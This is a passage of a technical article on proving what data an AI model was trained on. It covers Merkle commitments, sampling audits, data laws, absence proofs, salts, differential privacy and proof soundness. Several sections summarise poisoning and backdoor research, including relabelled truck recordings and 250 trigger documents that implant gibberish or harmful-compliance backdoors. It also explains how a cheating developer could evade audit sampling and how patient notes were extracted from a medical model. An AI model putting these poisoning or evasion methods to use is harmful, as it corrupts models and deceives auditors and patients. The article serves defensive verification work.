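| The hospital signs the dataset's root | The hospital issued exactly these records | The hospital, and whoever vouches for its public key |
| A camera signs a photograph | A certain device recorded these pixels | The camera's maker and the protection of its key |
| Editing software signs the new version | The software produced this image | The camera's maker and the software |
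| Proof of editing or compression | The image descends from a signed one by permitted edits | The camera's maker |
| zkTLS | A website served this page | The site, the issuer of its certificate and the notary |

### Forty-eight wrong labels

A signature protects data only from the moment of signing, and even slight tampering before then can ruin a model. In *Poisoned Acoustics*, Dahme (2025) trained a small network to recognise vehicles by their sound, using about 9,600 recordings from road junctions in Melbourne, only about 260 of them of trucks. Dahme relabelled 48 truck recordings, 0.5% of the dataset, as cars. The resulting model misclassified 95.7% of the trucks in the test as cars, while its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%.

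Overall accuracy is a poor way to detect an attack on one class because it can't fall by more than that class's share of the cases. If a rare cancer makes up 1% of a hospital's cases, a model could miss every one and lose at most one percentage point of accuracy.

The experiment is less dramatic than it sounds, because the 48 recordings were about a quarter of the trucks in the training set. An attack on a larger class would need more wrong labels. The original model was also weak, since calling everything a car would have scored about 84%. If it had recognised every truck, then missing nearly all of them should have lowered its score by about 2.6 points. Dahme considers a drop of that size normal variation between training runs, but the original model may also have recognised few trucks to begin with.

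Dahme's proposed defence is to have every stage of the pipeline sign its output before the next stage uses it. Each leaf of the Merkle tree is

SHA-256(identifier, label, hash of the sound file, hash of the processed file),

so changing one label changes the root. The training program compares the root with the signed one before it loads anything. When Dahme gave it a poisoned list of labels, it stopped with an error.

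This stops anyone who changes a label or a sound file between signing and training. It doesn't stop a labelling company that signs its own false labels, although Dahme's threat model includes a compromised one. Checking accuracy separately for each class would be a better defence against false labels, because the missing trucks would stand out.

The check also protects only an honest developer, because a dishonest one can switch it off. A proof of training on the signed root would fix this, since a developer who trained on a different list of labels could not produce a valid proof.

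### Testing the records inside the proof

A verifier can also learn something about the records without relying on whoever signed them. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest running a public classifier, a program that sorts records into categories, on a random sample of the committed data:

1. The developer commits to the dataset.
2. A random number that nobody knew beforehand selects the sample.
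3. The developer proves that each selected record is under the Merkle root and that the classifier gives a certain result for it.
4. The verifier learns how many records the classifier flagged, and nothing else about them.

Suppose the developer claims that its corpus contains almost no medical records, and the sample has n = 10,000 documents. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, limits the chance that the sample understates the true share by t or more to e^(−2nt²). Setting this chance to one in a million gives

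t = √(ln(10⁶) / 2n) = √(13.8 / 20,000) ≈ 0.026.

If the classifier flags 1% of the sample, the verifier can conclude that it would flag less than 3.6% of the whole corpus. In a corpus of a billion documents, that margin of 2.6 percentage points is 26 million documents.

A sample with no flagged documents allows a tighter bound. If the classifier would flag a share p of the corpus, the chance that none of the 10,000 sampled documents is flagged is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. This chance falls to one in a million when p is about 0.14%, so at most about 1.4 million flagged documents remain. To lower that bound to 1,000 documents, the verifier would need 13.8 million samples.

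The proving time depends on the classifier. If it is a language model with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and each document has 512 tokens, then at the speeds *zkLLMPoT* reports, 10,000 documents would take five to seven days on one GPU, and 13.8 million would take 18 to 26 years. A smaller classifier would be faster but probably make more mistakes.

Sampling therefore works for claims about large shares of the data but not for claims about rare records. If somebody has planted 250 poisoned documents in the billion, the sample of 10,000 has a 0.25% chance of including one. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues acknowledge that checking claims about content requires denser sampling than checking limits on computation. They expect that catching a determined cheat would take closer to 500 random checks, which they estimate would cost about $7 million.

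The developer can also reword documents until they pass the filter, because in this design it publishes a hash of the filter before training and so knows which classifier it will face. The auditor could counter this by choosing a second classifier after the commitment.

Repeating documents during training is another loophole. If 0.1% of the documents in the dataset are medical and the developer trains on them 100 times as often as on the others, medical text makes up about 9% of the training. The auditor should therefore sample from the batches the model trained on, which requires a proof or record of those batches.

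### What "approved" means in law

No classifier can distinguish a licensed copy of an article from an unlicensed one, because the words are the same. Whether a copy is licensed depends on contracts and copyright law, so someone has to define "approved" before a developer can prove that its data are approved. Current disclosure laws are of limited help, because they require developers to describe their data, and a truthful description can include data nobody approved.

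The EU's AI Office has had the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. According to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), providers must document relevant information, adopt a copyright policy and publish "sufficiently detailed" summaries of their training content. Under the European Commission's 2025 template, providers list their main sources, including the largest web domains they scraped, but need not list individual works.

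The maximum fine is 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

The hospital's diagnostic model would probably be exempt from the duty to publish a summary, since it isn't a general-purpose model. The rules for high-risk systems built into regulated products, which could include medical devices, do not apply until August 2028.

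Since January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training data. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) lists many of the summary's 12 topics, and a zero-knowledge proof could support what developers state on several of them.

| Topic in AB 2013 | What a proof could certify | What would stay open |
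|---|---|---|
| Number of data points | The exact number of records under the root | Whether the records are duplicates in other words |
| Sources or owners | Each record carries a named source's signature | Whether the source owned it |
| Bought or licensed | A signed licence covers each record | Whether the signer had the right to grant it |
| Personal information | An upper limit on the share that a classifier flags | What the classifier misses |
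| Cleaning and processing | The dataset results from running a declared filter on an earlier file | Where the earlier file came from |
| Dates of collection | The developer had the data by a certain day | When collection began |

The law requires much less than what is in the middle column. Developers may give ranges and estimates for the size of datasets that keep changing, and they don't have to attach evidence. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, calls the law "modest on its face".

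Even so, xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, is trying to block it, arguing that a partial account of its sources could show rivals which data to collect. A federal judge refused a preliminary injunction in March 2026. An appeals court heard the case on 18 November and had published no decision by 28 November, so the duty remains in force.

xAI could use a zero-knowledge proof to show that a licence from an approved list of publishers covers every record, without naming the publishers. This would not satisfy either law, because both require the developer to tell the public something about its sources, and a proof of this kind is designed to hide them. Zero-knowledge proofs could still be useful alongside a published summary, to show that the summary matches the committed dataset.

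The summary required by law may not tell an illustrator whether Grok trained on a particular drawing. According to Popular AI, it may name a dataset and a period of collection, but the law doesn't expressly require a searchable list of works. A copyright search like ZkAudit's could answer the illustrator's question directly, but only for the data that xAI had declared. The search would also have to recognise resized and cropped copies, since their hashes differ from the original's.

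## Whether a proof can show that nothing else was used

Searching xAI's declared data can't help the illustrator if xAI also trained on files it didn't declare. To rule that out, xAI would have to prove exclusivity, meaning that it trained on nothing else.

Proving that a developer used nothing else is harder than proving that a record is in the dataset. The developer can prove that a record is included with just the record and a short Merkle path, but to prove that it used nothing else, it has to rule out every other file in the world. The finished weights aren't enough to show this, because different data can produce the same weights. Suppose a model has a single weight that starts at 0 and moves halfway towards the value of each record. Training on 10 moves the weight to 5. Training on 6 and then 7 moves it to 3 and then to 5. Someone who sees only the final weight can't tell whether the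 developer trained on 10.

*Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar, 2023) was an early paper to set out this problem. It proposed a public trust that would collect web data and license it to AI companies for a share of their revenue. The trust would lose its bargaining power if companies quietly added their own data, so it would have to verify that a company had trained only on the trust's data and then deployed the same model. To rule out other data, the paper relied on proof-of-learning, the replay scheme based on saved checkpoints, but it acknowledged that no known method of choosing which checkpoints to replay had a formal guarantee.

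### Training from a known start

A full proof of training provides that guarantee if the training starts from random weights that anyone can reproduce. The developer proves that

W₀ = Init(seed) and W = Train(W₀, D; seed).

If the arithmetic is exact, the program, the seed and the committed data D determine W. The developer may have trained other models on stolen files, but W is still exactly what training on D alone would have produced.

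The starting weights must actually be random, and Chan and colleagues suggested a statistical test for this. Deriving them from a public seed is safer, because anyone can then generate the same weights and compare hashes.

The training program could also contain data. Liu and Sharma point out that a program with a whole training corpus built in would need no declared data, so their system measures the size of the compiled program. A size limit helps when the program is secret, but even one megabyte has room for 500 patient summaries of 2 kilobytes each. If the program is public, people can read it to check for built-in data.

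A little information can still enter through the settings. *SciCheck*, a framework by Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) for checking the training of scientific models, lets scientists experiment freely before they register a run and doesn't verify how they chose their settings. A developer could try 1,000 combinations and register the one that works best on a second hospital's patients. That choice conveys at most about 10 bits, which is far too little to store a patient's record but can bias the model towards that hospital's patients.

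### Knowledge that comes in by another route

Most developers fine-tune a model that someone has already trained, and the proof then covers only the fine-tuning. If the single weight from the earlier example starts at 8 because of another hospital's data, three approved records with the value 4 move it to 6, then 5, then 4.5. If it had started at 0, the same records would have moved it to 3.5. The remaining difference of 1 comes from the other hospital's data, but the proof is valid in both cases.

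Liu and Sharma make no claim about the starting weights in their system. They give the weights to the verifier and assume that inspection would reveal anything improper. This is optimistic when there are several billion weights. Proving how the starting weights were trained would remove the need for this assumption, but such a proof is not yet practical for a large language model.

Dates offer an easy partial solution. If a public log recorded the base model's hash in 2024, the model can't have learned from a patient record written in 2025. This doesn't help the author of a novel published in 2010, because the novel is older than the log entry.

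The developer can also launder data through a second model. Suppose it trains one model on a stolen archive and has that model write 100,000 fictional case histories, in which rare side effects turn up about as often as in the real files. It then commits to the fictional histories, trains the diagnostic model on them from random weights, and proves every step. The stolen records are absent from the dataset, but the diagnostic model has still learned much of what it could have learned from them. In 2023, Chan and colleagues cited evidence that synthetic text could provide a significant part of the benefit of human text in pre-training. They worried that this would weaken the trust's bargaining position, but it also makes it less useful to prove that the records are absent from the dataset.

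To rule this out, the developer would have to prove which model wrote each synthetic record and how that model was trained. Sable reaches 41 to 65 tokens per second for a model with 32 billion parameters, so proving the origin of a billion synthetic tokens would take one GPU six to nine months. Even then, a dishonest developer could pass the histories off as human work unless every record needed a source's signature.

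A developer can also keep training after the check. Chan and colleagues wanted the cloud company that runs the model to compare the hash of the deployed weights with the hash of the verified ones. They thought the trust could do little if the developer used its own computers and nobody else had the weights. Proofs of inference have since addressed this case by letting a user check each reply against the commitment from the proof of training.

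Even with those proofs, a server can also look up a banned record and paste it into the prompt, so that the model uses the record without any change to its weights. The safeguards that expose hidden instructions would expose this too.

### Proving that a record is absent

An owner often wants to know only whether the developer used a particular file. A path in an ordinary Merkle tree can't prove that the file is absent, because it shows only what is in one place and the file could be in another. If the developer sorts the entries first, paths to the two adjacent entries that the file would fall between are enough to prove it is absent.

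Suppose a dataset has four records, and their hashes, shortened to two digits, are 17, 29, 46 and 83.

```
            root
          /      \
       N12        N34
      /   \      /   \
    17     29  46     83
```

A publisher asks about a file whose hash is 35.

1. The developer gives the Merkle paths for 29 and 46.
2. The publisher checks that both paths lead to the root and that the two entries are in places 2 and 3.
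3. Since 35 lies between 29 and 46 and there is no place between them, the file isn't in the tree.

For a hash below 17 or above 83, the developer shows the first or last entry. The method fails if the tree isn't sorted. With the order 17, 29, 46, 35, the publisher's check would pass even though the file is in the tree. The developer therefore has to prove once that each entry is larger than the one before it, and the proof of training has to use batches from this same tree.

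Sun and Zhang (2023) proposed a different kind of tree in *PoT*, a workshop paper, and developed it in zkDL, their proof system for training steps. In their tree, the hash of a record determines its place. Reading the hash from left to right, each 0 means "go left" and each 1 means "go right". With hashes of three bits and records at 000, 010 and 011, the tree looks like this:

```
                root
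              /      \
             0        1 (empty)
          /     \
        00       01
       /  \     /  \
    000   001  010  011
         (empty)
```

If an artist's drawing hashes to 101, it could only be on the right-hand side. The trainer claims that this whole side is empty, and the artist checks this by hashing the empty marker with the value of node 0 and comparing the result with the root.

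The protocol relies on a verifier that everyone trusts, such as a government agency. This verifier checks the proofs of training, rebuilds the tree from the commitments to the records, and signs the root together with the commitment to the model. Owners can then ask about their own files without checking the training. The trainer and the owner must get the same hash for the same file, so these commitments leave out the secret random number that normally hides a record.

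Sun and Zhang tested the queries on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. Confirming that an image was absent took about 0.05 milliseconds, compared with 14 seconds for loading and scanning the whole dataset. With SHA-256, confirming that an image was present took about 17 milliseconds, because the path then runs through all 256 bits instead of stopping at the first empty branch. Building the tree took ten minutes. If that time grows in proportion to the number of records, the same server would take about 139 days to build a tree for a billion records.

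The reported accuracy is 100%, but only for exact copies. Adding a comma to a banned article gives it an unrelated hash, which almost certainly leads to an empty branch. The developer can then produce a correct proof that the original article is absent.

Matching shorter passages makes evasion a bit harder. In Liu and Sharma's sample code, each passage hash in a record covers 32 consecutive tokens. A developer could defeat this in a 1,000-token article by changing every 32nd token, which is 31 changes. Paraphrasing the article with a language model would also work, and the developer wouldn't need to count tokens.

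To find paraphrases, the auditor has to compare meanings, and no tree can narrow the search. With ZkAudit, the auditor could ask for the most similar record in the whole corpus. If a language model with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters computes a fingerprint for each document, proving that computation for a billion documents would take 1,300 to 1,900 years on one GPU at the speeds *zkLLMPoT* reports. The developer would have to do this only once and could compare later queries with the stored fingerprints.

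Someone would still have to decide how similar is too similar. An encyclopedia's summary of a novel contains much of the plot, and a textbook may restate the findings of a banned article in different words. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) calls membership in a training set "an inherently fuzzy concept" and argues that definitions should also cover where the data came from and how developers processed them.

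The developer's disclosures determine how much Training Witnesses, Liu and Sharma's system, can certify about which texts were excluded from training. If the developer publishes everything, verifiers can check which texts it used and which it didn't. The system certifies nothing to customers who can only send queries to the model, as with the hospital's diagnostic model.

The paper is inconsistent about what can be checked when only the weights are public. Its table includes the benchmark check in that case, but according to the caption, only fully open training protects against "exclusion attacks", which the text defines as falsely claiming to have withheld a sample. The table is probably right, because the check needs only the record.

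### A bank that can't show its records

A data owner who asks whether a file was used in training may be unable to reveal that file. *Verifiable Data Provenance in Machine Learning Training*, a TU Delft master's thesis by Sharma (2026; not the co-author of Training Witnesses), considers a bank that suspects a fintech company of training on stolen customer records. To prove it, the bank would have to disclose the records, which might violate European data protection law.

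The protocol has three parties:

1. Before training, the bank publishes a commitment to its authorised records on a ledger.
2. The fintech company publishes a commitment to its training data, trains its model and submits a proof.
3. An auditor checks that each training step used the committed data, and checks each training record against the bank's set. The auditor sees only the proof and the public commitments.

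The check against the bank's set uses zero-knowledge sets, a 2003 method for proving that an item is or isn't in a committed set without revealing anything else about the set. Because the protocol also proves the training steps, the company shouldn't be able to leave the stolen records out of its commitment and train on them anyway.

Sharma tested the protocol on a public dataset of credit-card customers. With batches of 256 customers and 23 facts about each, proving one step took about 3 seconds and checking it took about half a second. The check against the bank's set added 20 kilobytes and 4.5 milliseconds per record, regardless of the set's size. For 30,000 customers, this check would add 600 megabytes and a little over two minutes.

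The models were only linear and logistic regression. A more serious limitation is that the protocol doesn't ensure that its two checks cover the same data. The proof of training uses commitments to columns, such as all the customers' ages, while the check against the bank's set uses commitments to rows, one per customer. A dishonest company could commit to the stolen records in the columns and to invented customers in the rows, and both checks would pass. Sharma calls closing this gap the highest priority for future work. Until someone closes it, the protocol can't show that a company determined to cheat used nothing else.

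It also needs the company's cooperation, so a court or a regulator would have to demand the proof. And because it relies on exact matches, changing each stolen balance by one cent would make the records look new.

### Two hundred and fifty documents

Proving a sample of a training run takes much less computation than proving all of it, but of all the claims a proof might support, sampling is weakest for the claim that no other data was used, because a small amount of undeclared data can matter a great deal. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on text that included documents in which a trigger phrase was followed by gibberish. With 250 of these documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, but the attack failed with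 100. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. However, producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and they didn't test whether the backdoors would survive the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor.

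How likely an auditor is to catch 250 undeclared documents depends on how the developer spreads them over the run.

| Poisoned documents per step | Altered steps | Escape if 1% of steps are checked | Escape if 10% are checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250 | 8% | Almost never |
| 5 | 50 | 61% | 0.5% |
| 25 | 10 | 90% | 35% |
| 250 | 1 | 99% | 90% |

Liu and Sharma report near-certain detection of any meaningful amount of poisoning with checks on 1% of steps, but their test attacks were spread uniformly over the run. A developer cheating on purpose has no reason to spread the poisoned data out this way. The 250 documents in the poisoning experiments averaged 1,680 tokens, or 420,000 tokens in total, so they would all fit in a single batch of 2 million tokens.

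A single step may not be enough to plant the backdoor. When Souly and colleagues poisoned a larger share of each batch, up to half, the attack needed more poisoned examples in total. They suspect that a model has to take a certain number of steps on poisoned data before it learns the behaviour. If so, a cheat would have to spread the documents over several steps, which would give the auditor more chances to find them. But even ten poisoned steps would usually escape a 1% check.

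A dishonest developer also has more options than the attacker in these experiments, who could only change documents. The developer can use a larger step size for the poisoned batch or edit the weights directly. An auditor could enforce a cap on how far the weights move at each step, which takes far less computation than recomputing gradients over millions of tokens. It is unknown whether a cap tight enough to stop the attack would still allow normal training.

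None of these checks, nor even a full proof of training, would catch the attack that Souly and colleagues consider, in which an outsider plants documents on the public web. An honest developer collects the documents, commits to them and trains on them, so they are part of the declared data.

### What statistical tests can add

When the developer refuses to cooperate, an outsider can only test the finished model. Sun and Zhang cite accuracies of 59.0 to 63.7% for membership inference on CIFAR-10, where guessing would give 50%.

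That is weak evidence about one image but can be strong evidence about a large collection. Suppose a publisher tests 1,000 works, and the test is right 63.7% of the time whether or not a work was in the training data. It would flag about 637 works if the developer had used them all and about 363 if it had used none. Random variation would be about 15 either way, provided the errors are independent. But if the developer had used just ten of the works, the expected count would rise only from 363 to 366, which the publisher wouldn't notice. A low count can therefore show that the developer didn't use most of the collection, but it can't show that the developer used none of it.

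Even a high count is open to dispute. To know how often a test gives a false positive, the publisher would need an otherwise identical model trained without the works, and only the developer could train one. Older or more popular works may also be easier to predict even if the model wasn't trained on them.

Monitoring the training run instead of testing the finished model doesn't solve the problem. Nguyen and colleagues compare statistics of a run's gradients with those of an honest reference run, which catches tampering that affects every step strongly enough. They list training on forbidden data among the attacks they want to stop, but they tested that attack only by mislabeling training examples. A few extra records in a long run would change the gradient statistics much less.

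Owners can get better evidence by planting canaries, unique strings that appear nowhere else. Suppose a publisher picks one code at random from a million possible codes and puts it in its archive. A model that wasn't trained on the archive would have only a one-in-a-million chance of giving that code a higher probability than all the others. The publisher doesn't need a second model for comparison, because it can compare the planted code with the unused ones. But it has to plant the code before anyone copies the archive.

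Chan and colleagues planned to mark the trust's data in a similar way, with secret pairs of inputs and answers that a model would learn in training. They were unsure whether any method could make the marks both hard to find and reliable after a single pass through the data. Such marks can also only show that marked data was used. A company that trained on both the trust's data and its own data would reproduce every mark and pass the test. A developer that removed the publisher's code from the archive would appear not to have used the archive, even if it had trained on everything else in it.

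## What is revealed even when the proof reveals nothing

Models leak some of their training data, so outsiders can test a finished model for traces of it. A zero-knowledge proof does not prevent this. It guarantees only that the verifier learns nothing from the proof beyond what they could already work out from the statement.

Cryptographers define this with a simulator, a program that receives the public statement but none of the private data. A proof system is zero-knowledge if the simulator can produce transcripts that no feasible computation can tell from real ones, just as the verifier in the toy example could write down "2, 2, 4" without the secret exponent. Anything a regulator could extract from a real proof, it could therefore also extract from one made without the patients' records. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues use a definition in which this holds even if the verifier already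 has other information, such as a list of the hospital's patients. They claim this property for proofs that a verifier receives one after another in a single audit, but not for many audits running at once.

But the simulator is given the statement as an input, so zero-knowledge does not hide what the statement itself reveals. If the developer proves that every record in its dataset comes from a patient with HIV, anyone who knows that a neighbour's record is in the dataset learns the neighbour's diagnosis, however good the proof is.

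### What the statement gives away

A statement about training often includes the number of records, the number of steps and the architecture. A rival who knows the number of steps, the batch size and the number of parameters can estimate what the run cost.

Baker and colleagues objected to exposing the architecture, and even the length of a proof can reveal part of it. In the sumcheck protocol for matrix products, 12 rounds mean the matrices are more than 2,048 and at most 4,096 numbers wide.

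The private specification that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose is meant to hide everything about the architecture except the number of layers and the rough scale. But their list of public information also includes the training schedule, the sizes of the proofs and the positions of the sampled entries. Those positions could reveal the width of a matrix. If the auditor sees 4,605 random column numbers from a matrix with 16,384 columns, the highest will usually be within about ten of 16,384. The developer could keep the width hidden by deriving the positions inside the proof, from the auditor's seed and the secret width.

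Their checking program also accepts only operations from a published list. A developer that invents an operation it can't build from those on the list would have to get it added, which would reveal it. The private specification therefore protects new combinations of familiar operations better than it protects new operations, which may be the more valuable secrets.

### Guessing what a hash hides

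The public commitments can leak too, if they leave out the random number that hides the data, which engineers call a salt. Suppose a record contains a birth date and a five-digit postcode. A hundred years of birthdays and 100,000 postcodes give

100 × 365 × 100,000 = 3.65 billion

possible records. A GPU can compute more than a billion SHA-256 hashes per second, so it can hash every possible record in under four seconds and see which one matches.

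With a salt, the hospital publishes H(salt, birth date, postcode) instead. A salt of 128 random bits has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. To rule out even one combination of birth date and postcode, the attacker would have to hash it with every possible salt, which would take about 10²² years at a billion hashes per second.

Each record needs its own salt. If the hospital reused one salt for every record, opening a single record to an auditor would reveal it, and the auditor could guess the contents of all the others in seconds. The IETF's *Selective Disclosure for JSON Web Tokens*, an internet standard for digital credentials, lets people reveal some fields of a signed document and hide the rest. It gives each hidden field a salt. OpenWallet Foundation Labs' *Selective Disclosure Mechanics* lists the requirements: a salt must be unpredictable, have at least 128 bits and never be reused.

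The records need salts even if only the Merkle root is published. Suppose a former employee has copies of all but one of a million records. The employee can check each guess at the missing record against the root by computing only about 21 hashes. Trying all 3.65 billion possibilities would take a little over a minute.

The private specification has a similar weakness, because the published formula hashes it without a separate salt. A rival could guess common layer counts and widths, hash each guess, and compare it with the developer's hash. The specification also includes the random seeds for training, which work as a salt if they are long and secret, but give no protection if the developer publishes them to show that it didn't pick a favourable run.

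Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues protect the hashes of network traffic with a secret key, since an auditor might otherwise guess predictable traffic and check the guess against its hash. In the strongest version of their design, the auditor owns the network tap but must not learn the key inside it. Their security analysis assumes that nobody compromises the tap.

Salts matter even more on a ledger, because it keeps every commitment permanently. In July 2026 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, published the final version of its *Guidelines on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies*. According to PPC Land's *EDPB forces blockchain firms to avoid storing personal data on chain*, unsalted hashes are generally too weak for a public blockchain under the guidelines, and even a salted hash of personal data counts as personal data.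 The hospital therefore has good reason to publish one root and keep the hashes of individual patients private.

The board has also warned that even perfect encryption "will be overtaken by time" on a ledger that lasts indefinitely, as PPC Land's *European data watchdog issues blockchain processing guidelines* reports. Perfectly hiding commitments avoid this problem because they fit every possible record equally well. Modulo 23, for example, a developer can commit to a number m by picking a random r and publishing 2ᵐ × 3ʳ. The value 18 fits both m = 1 with r = 2 and m = 5 with r = 7. Every other m also has a matching r, so no future computer could determine which m the developer chose. The commitment binds the developer only as long as the developer can't find a second matching pair, which is easy modulo 23 but infeasible with the much larger numbers real systems use.

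### Two harmless questions

Salts don't protect information that the developer reveals in its answers. In ZkAudit, an auditor can ask any question about the committed data. Suppose the auditor asks two:

1. How many patients in the dataset have HIV? The developer proves that the answer is 412.
2. How many have HIV, leaving out anyone born on 3 March 1961 who lives in postcode 45402? The developer proves that the answer is 411.

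Suppose an auditor asks how many patients in the training data have HIV, then asks for the same count without patients who have a particular birth date and postcode. If the second count is one lower and only one patient has that birth date and postcode, the auditor now knows that this patient has HIV, even though both answers were proved in zero knowledge. Requiring a minimum group size wouldn't help, because both groups are large. The same leak can happen by accident if the auditor asks the first question before and after a patient withdraws consent.

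Baker and colleagues suggest that audits could give only yes-or-no answers, since even a few kilobytes of output might leak algorithms or some of the data. But an auditor can combine many such answers to learn an exact number. Each time the auditor asks whether a count is above the midpoint of the possible range, the answer halves that range, so 20 questions are enough to find any count up to a million. Baker and colleagues also suggest allowing more detailed answers when a result is ambiguous, which would leak more.

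The developer could refuse to answer two questions about groups that differ by only a few people. An auditor can get round this with three questions. Suppose the first two answers are that 412 patients have HIV and that 200 of them are women. The auditor then asks how many people have HIV in a group made up of all the men and one particular woman. If the answer is 213, she has HIV, because 200 + 213 is one more than 412. The developer's rule doesn't prevent this, because no two of the three groups are nearly the same. It is safer to agree on the whole list of questions in advance and check what the answers reveal together.

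The developer can also add random noise to its answers. Under differential privacy, the standard measure of this protection, adding or removing one patient may change the probability of any answer by at most a factor of e^ε, where a smaller ε means more privacy. For a count, noise with an average size of 1/ε is enough. With ε = 0.1, the average size is 10, so the auditor might receive 405 and 423 instead of 412 and 411, and could learn almost nothing about the patient from the difference.

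The protection weakens with every question because the values of ε add up. After 10 questions at ε = 0.1, the factor is e¹, or about 2.7. After 100 questions it is e¹⁰, or about 22,000. The developer therefore still has to stop answering at some point.

A dishonest developer could choose noise that hides violations, for example by adding −5 to hide five unlicensed records. To prevent this, the developer can commit to a secret random number before the auditor supplies another, and then prove that it derived the noise from both. The auditor doesn't know the developer's number, so it can't calculate the noise and subtract it.

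Noise works well for questions about large groups, such as what share of the records is medical. It doesn't work for exclusivity, because the auditor needs to know whether the number of forbidden records is exactly zero, and an answer that may be off by 10 can't show that.

### A model that repeats its records

A developer that answers no questions about its data can still leak records through the model. *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues, 2026) measured this leakage in a 9-billion-parameter language model. The researchers trained it further on 378,035 notes about 26,948 patients of American family doctors, then asked it to write notes about particular patients.

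When given only public facts such as age and occupation, the model did no better than chance at revealing sensitive diagnoses. It was then given what an appointment reminder might contain: the patient's name and date of birth, the date of the latest visit, the doctor's name and the location of the practice. In 95.9% of cases, the model wrote a note containing at least 30 consecutive tokens from that patient's records. These notes drew on an average of 2.81 different records. The attack used only prompts, so keeping the weights secret would not have stopped it.

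A model can reproduce a passage word for word without leaking its training data. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) points out that this can happen because the passage is predictable, so researchers need to compare the result with text the model never saw. But *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) argues that memorisation is the overwhelmingly plausible explanation when the copied text is long and unique.

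Ronaghi and colleagues found that 36% of the copied tokens were template phrases, such as lists of symptoms the patient didn't have. They also measured how well the model identified patients with HIV, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.82 for patients whose notes were in the training data and 0.50 for similar patients whose notes weren't, so it had learned these diagnoses from the patients' own notes.

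When the model disclosed HIV in this test, it was almost always right, but nearly half of the test patients had HIV, compared with only about 1% of patients in the training data. Among all the training patients, even one false alarm per 100 patients without HIV would make about half the disclosures wrong, or more if the model missed some real cases.

The experiment was also close to a worst case. The notes still contained names, the model was trained on them three times, and every patient in the training data had at least one sensitive diagnosis. The model had not been further trained to act as an assistant, and that training might suppress such copying. Ronaghi and colleagues say their results show that serious leakage can happen, not how common it is.

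A proof of training could make such a leak more harmful. Someone who extracts a note from an uncertified model can't be sure the patient exists, but a certificate that the model was trained on real hospital records makes the note more credible. If the hospital had also published unsalted hashes of its records, an attacker who extracted a complete record could hash it and confirm it was genuine.

The developer can reduce the leak by adding noise during training, which a proof can cover, and by removing repeated text. Doctors often copy passages from one note to the next, and 37.5% of the revealing passages specific to one patient appeared in several of that patient's notes.

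### Hidden from whom

A zero-knowledge proof hides the data only from people who check the proof. The developer still sees the patients' records, and so does anyone it hires to compute the proofs.

| Who | What they receive | What protects the patients |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Commitments, proofs and audit answers | Zero-knowledge, salts, and limits on questions |
| Public | Published commitments and proofs, and the model's answers | Zero-knowledge, salts, and training that limits memorisation |
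| Developer | The records | The contract with the hospital, or a secure enclave |
| Outside proving company | The records, the weights and the salts | A contract, a secure enclave, or splitting the data |

The hospital may be willing to tell a regulator things that it wouldn't tell the public. Interactive proofs are useful here because a newspaper would have no reason to believe a leaked transcript, which the regulator could have written without the developer. The regulator could still leak the answer and ask the newspaper to take its word for it.

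Many developers would probably want to hire another company to compute their proofs, since this can take far more computing power than they own. Normally the company needs the witness, which includes the records and the weights. Encrypting them in transit doesn't hide them from the company, which has to decrypt them before computing the proof. It could then keep a copy and use the salts to show others that the copy is genuine.

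Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues avoid this by having the developer run its own prover. If the developer trusts the hardware, the proving company could instead use a secure enclave, which, as Allen and colleagues explain, can hide a program and its input and output. Hiring provers through a blockchain does not solve the problem, because blockchains don't keep data confidential by default.

The developer can also split each secret number between several companies. To hide the number 8 modulo 23, it could give one company a random number, say 15, and another company 16, since 15 + 16 = 31, which leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 23. Neither company learns anything from its own share, but if the companies pool their shares, they can recover all the records. The companies can add secret numbers by adding their shares separately, but multiplying secret numbers normally requires exchanging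 messages, and proofs about neural networks involve billions of multiplications.

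## Whether the proof systems themselves can be trusted

A developer that hires an outside company to compute its proofs may expose its data, but the regulator doesn't have to trust that company, because soundness is supposed to hold against any prover, however dishonest. But soundness is proved for the protocol on paper, and the regulator relies on software that implements it. A proof can pass the regulator's check and still mislead if the equations describe a slightly different model from the one in use, if the software contains a mistake, or if a mathematical assumption behind the system is false.

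### Rounding that hides a violation

Rounding can make a proof misleading when the claim covers many inputs. For example, a robustness certificate might state that small measurement errors never change a diagnosis. Nobody can test every error, so the prover uses interval analysis, which computes a lower and an upper bound for each number the model computes.

Suppose the certificate is for the claim that a patient's risk score stays below 0.5 for all measurements in a range. The score is the sum of three products, and at the top of the range each product is 0.4 × 0.42 = 0.168. The highest score is therefore 0.504, and the claim is false. A circuit that keeps two decimal places and rounds down computes 0.16 for each product and 0.48 for the sum, so the developer can produce a valid proof of the false claim.

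*Azkaban* (Baluta et al., 2026) reports that earlier zero-knowledge certification protocols overlooked this problem. The certification methods were designed for real numbers, but proof systems use fixed-point arithmetic, which loses even more precision than ordinary computer arithmetic. Azkaban uses interval operations that remain sound in a finite field. In the example, a sound method would round the upper bounds up to 0.17 each, for a total of 0.51, and the certificate would correctly fail.

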